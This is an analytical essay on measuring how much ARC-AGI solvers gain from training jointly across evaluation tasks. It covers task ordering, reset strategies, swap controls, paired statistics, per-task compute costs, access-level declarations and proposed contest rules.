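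A growing program library could do well or badly just because of the order in which the tasks arrive. The usual test for image classifiers that keep adapting has this weakness. According to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), the test presents different kinds of image damage one after another in a single fixed order, without resetting the classifier.

*What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026) has a better design. It compares systems that reset after every episode of a simulated control task with systems that go on learning. The learning systems play three groups of 50 episodes in rotated orders. An ARC test could do the same by dividing 120 hidden tasks at random into three groups of 40:

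```
            first    second    third
order 1       P         Q         R
order 2       Q         R         P
order 3       R         P         Q
```

Across the three orders, each column contains all 120 tasks. If the score rises from the first column to the third, easier tasks can't explain the rise, so experience is the likely cause. Three orders are a tiny sample of those possible, so reshuffling the groups and repeating the test would be worthwhile if the budget allows.

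A system that adapts at test time can sometimes do better by forgetting some of what it has learned. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) compares several ways of resetting an image classifier as it adapts. Resetting all its weights at regular intervals raised accuracy on the hardest images from 11.8% to 14.1%, but slightly lowered it on the easier ones. The more selective method that the paper proposes raised average accuracy from 33.9% to 37.3%. An ARC developer should therefore be free to choose what the system forgets in the sequence condition, as long as they fix the method in advance and publish it.

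### Keeping the comparison fair

Given Bronskill and colleagues' result, developers should not run a system designed for a batch on a single task and treat the whole drop in score as the cross-task gain. They should be able to choose separate settings, such as the learning rate and number of training steps, for the batch and single-task conditions. They should choose these settings using training tasks they have set aside, because tuning on the evaluation tasks would inflate the scores.

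Computing time is harder to equalise. Suppose a joint run on 120 tasks takes an hour and a half. If separate runs have to share the same total time, each task gets 45 seconds and the network hardly trains. If each task gets as much practice as it had in the joint run, the separate runs together take far longer. The cross-task gain should be measured with equal practice per task, because it is meant to measure the value of the other tasks' information. A second comparison at equal total computing time would show which approach is more practical. Reports should give the total computing time for every condition, including any training before the test.

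Even with equal practice, the gain could have two sources. The other tasks might contain relevant rules, or they might just give the network more practice with grids and colours. A replacement check can separate these. For each target task, the tester replaces the other evaluation tasks with the same number of unrelated ones, keeping the grid sizes and the amount of training as similar as possible. If S_swap is the resulting score, then:

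```
cross-task gain  =  (S_joint − S_swap)  +  (S_swap − S_alone)
```

Suppose a system scores 44% when given the other evaluation tasks, 39% when given the replacements, and 36% when given each task alone. Its cross-task gain is 8 points, of which 5 come from the content of the other evaluation tasks and 3 from having more material of any kind.

Unrelated tasks are hard to find because ARC tasks share so many concepts. A tester could shuffle the output grids of ordinary tasks, so that the grids look normal but no rule connects inputs to outputs. But these nonsense examples might harm the network, and S_swap could fall below S_alone. It would be safer to run the check twice, once with shuffled tasks and once with sensible tasks whose rules have little in common with those in the evaluation set.

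The full check needs a separate run for every target, because two targets in the same batch could help each other. A rougher version needs only two runs, in which the tester replaces half the evaluation tasks and scores the other half, then swaps the halves. If the falling-cells task goes from right to wrong in the run without the shelf task, that suggests the shelf task was helping, though the tester would have to repeat the runs to rule out chance.

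### What the separate runs would cost

The second version of the small transformer takes 1.5 hours and 67 cents for a full run. Retraining it separately for each of 120 hidden tasks would take:

```
time       120 × 1.5 hours   =  180 processor-hours
cost       120 × $0.67       =  about $80
machines   180 / 12          =  15 processors to finish in 12 hours
```

Each of the 15 processors would do eight runs and finish after 12 hours, which leaves no margin. With 18 processors, each would do at most seven runs, and the test would take ten and a half hours. The estimate is probably too high, because the 1.5-hour run also trained on 400 evaluation tasks. If leaving out the other evaluation tasks halved the training time, the total would be about 90 processor-hours and $40.

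ARC Prize could afford this for a verified score. Its testing policy allows submissions to run on processors rented from outside companies, at a cost of up to $10,000 per run. The yearly contest has a much tighter limit of four processors for 12 hours, or 12 processor-minutes for each of the 240 hidden tasks. An older note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* gives contest systems a budget of $50 for 120 tasks, which is between the $40 and $80 estimates.

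Larger systems would be harder to test. HRM's joint run on 100 semi-private tasks took more than nine hours. Running each task separately would take about 230 hours on the same machine, even if each run took only a quarter as long as the joint run. ARC Prize could test a random sample of the tasks separately, but the result would be much less precise.

### How many tasks are enough

The most precise way to measure the gain is to compare the two conditions task by task. Suppose that a system attempts the same 400 tasks in both:

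| | Solved alone | Not solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved jointly** | 120 | 60 |
| **Not solved jointly** | 40 | 180 |

The system scores 45% jointly and 40% alone. The 300 tasks with the same result in both conditions don't affect the gain, which depends only on the other 100:

```
gain             =  (60 − 40) / 400                         =  5 points
standard error   =  √( 60 + 40 − (60 − 40)² / 400 ) / 400   ≈  2.5 points
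```

The 95% range is roughly 0 to 10 points, so even with 400 tasks, this gain is barely distinguishable from none. If joint training made no real difference, the 100 changed results would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40 about one time in 18. Ignoring the pairing would raise the standard error to about 3.5 points.

With 120 hidden tasks and the same proportions, 18 tasks would be solved only jointly and 12 only alone. The gain would still be 5 points, but its standard error would be about 4.5 points. Detecting such a gain 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance threshold would take nearly 800 tasks. One hidden ARC-AGI-2 set could therefore be enough to detect a very large effect, but not to detect a 5-point gain reliably.

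Some of the 100 changes would also have happened between two joint runs, because the networks start from different random weights. The tester should run each condition several times and average the results for each task. This reduces the random variation but can't make up for having too few tasks.

### What to declare and what to keep hidden

Every score should come with an access level, written precisely enough for someone else to repeat the test. For the second version of the small transformer, it might read:

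```
Before the test        nothing; random starting weights
During the test        training tasks, with answers
                       demonstration pairs of all evaluation tasks
                       target's test input, read but not trained on
Tasks arrive           all together
Feedback               none
Augmentation           rotations, reflections and recolouring
```

ARC Prize could record this in its configuration files, which must already state which tools a model may use. It also audits the code of the submissions it verifies, but auditing would matter less if the testing software controlled access to the tasks directly. For the alone condition, staff could run 120 fresh copies of the developer's notebook, each with a dataset that contains only one evaluation task. For the sequence condition, the software could hold back each task until the system had answered the previous one.

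The declaration should list every dataset by name. The public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 overlap, and mvakde warns developers who test on the public sets not to mix the two carelessly. A developer who does so could train on an evaluation task's answer without noticing.

The hidden tasks should be new to both the developers and the models. ARC Prize already helps by releasing a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. In a test with several conditions, it should also withhold the scores until every run has finished, so that a developer can't use the score from one condition to adjust the system for the next. ARC Prize could then publish the four numbers in the paired table without identifying any task.

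### Rival rules

Others would prefer to ban some kinds of training. The main proposals would each change what an ARC score measures:

| Rule | What the score would measure | Who would lose most | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training before submission | Learning from ARC's tasks within the time limit | Language models and systems that need long preparation | Limit the size of the submission and have the organisers choose the random starting weights |
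| No synthetic data | Learning from tasks written by people | Systems that use large collections of generated tasks | Retrain open systems from published data; nobody outside the company could check a commercial model |
| No joint training | Solving each task alone | HRM, TRM and the small transformer | Give each task to a freshly reset copy |
| Separate reporting | Whatever the label states | Systems too slow to run in every condition | Control access during the run and print the label beside the score |

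Vakde proposed the ban on training before submission. Models would have to train from scratch during the contest's 12 hours, which would guarantee that none had been trained on synthetic tasks beforehand. He considers this realistic because his own transformer already does it, and he cites OpenAI's Parameter Golf and the Modded NanoGPT Speedrun as contests with comparable restrictions.

This rule would make comparisons between small networks much cleaner, but it would exclude systems trained in advance, such as NVARC, which won in 2025. It would also encourage joint training. An entrant who started from random weights and trained separately on each task would have 12 minutes per task on one processor, less than the 20 minutes CompressARC needs on a different card. A joint run would spread its training over the whole batch. The rule couldn't exclude knowledge that people build into a network's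 design.

mvakde has also called for a ban on synthetic data for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. He thinks such data made sense until 2024, when neural networks did badly on the benchmark, but that everyone now knows they can learn almost anything from enough examples. The ban would affect many of the strongest contest systems. NVIDIA explains that the NVARC team moved its heavy reasoning into a pipeline that generated tasks before the contest, so that smaller models could run within the time limit. In 2024, according to ARC Prize, Akyürek's team improved its joint entry with another group by training on 400,000 synthetic tasks.

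A workable ban on synthetic data would have to list the permitted transformations, because it isn't obvious where synthetic data begins. Hu and colleagues say they trained VARC solely on ARC data, but that data included generated pairs. A rotated or recoloured grid is also artificial, and mvakde's *Why all ARC-AGI solvers fail today (and how to fix them)* treats augmentation as a kind of synthetic data. Under that definition, the ban would exclude both of his transformers and the methods behind the top scores of 2024 and 2025, which ARC Prize attributes partly to augmentation.

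A ban on joint training would be the easiest rule to enforce and would directly answer the critics' complaint. It would hardly affect NVARC if, as NVIDIA describes, the system learns each puzzle at test time from that puzzle's own examples. But it would forbid the shared fine-tuning that *How to Train Your HRM* recommends, which may be useful wherever work arrives in batches. Organisers would also have to decide whether to let systems use memories of earlier tasks, as human test-takers do all the time.

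Separate reporting would avoid these exclusions. mvakde supports a version of this, with separate charts for different types of model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* already puts contest systems in their own category because they run under special computing limits. But that category doesn't show whether a system trained on one task or on all of them, so the access level would need its own column.

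Too many categories would let almost every system come first in something. A better protocol would keep one chart for each benchmark, with columns for the alone, sequence and joint scores, and rank systems only within a column. If a developer couldn't afford the separate runs, the alone column would show "not measured", so nobody could mistake a joint score for evidence that the system can solve a task without access to the others.
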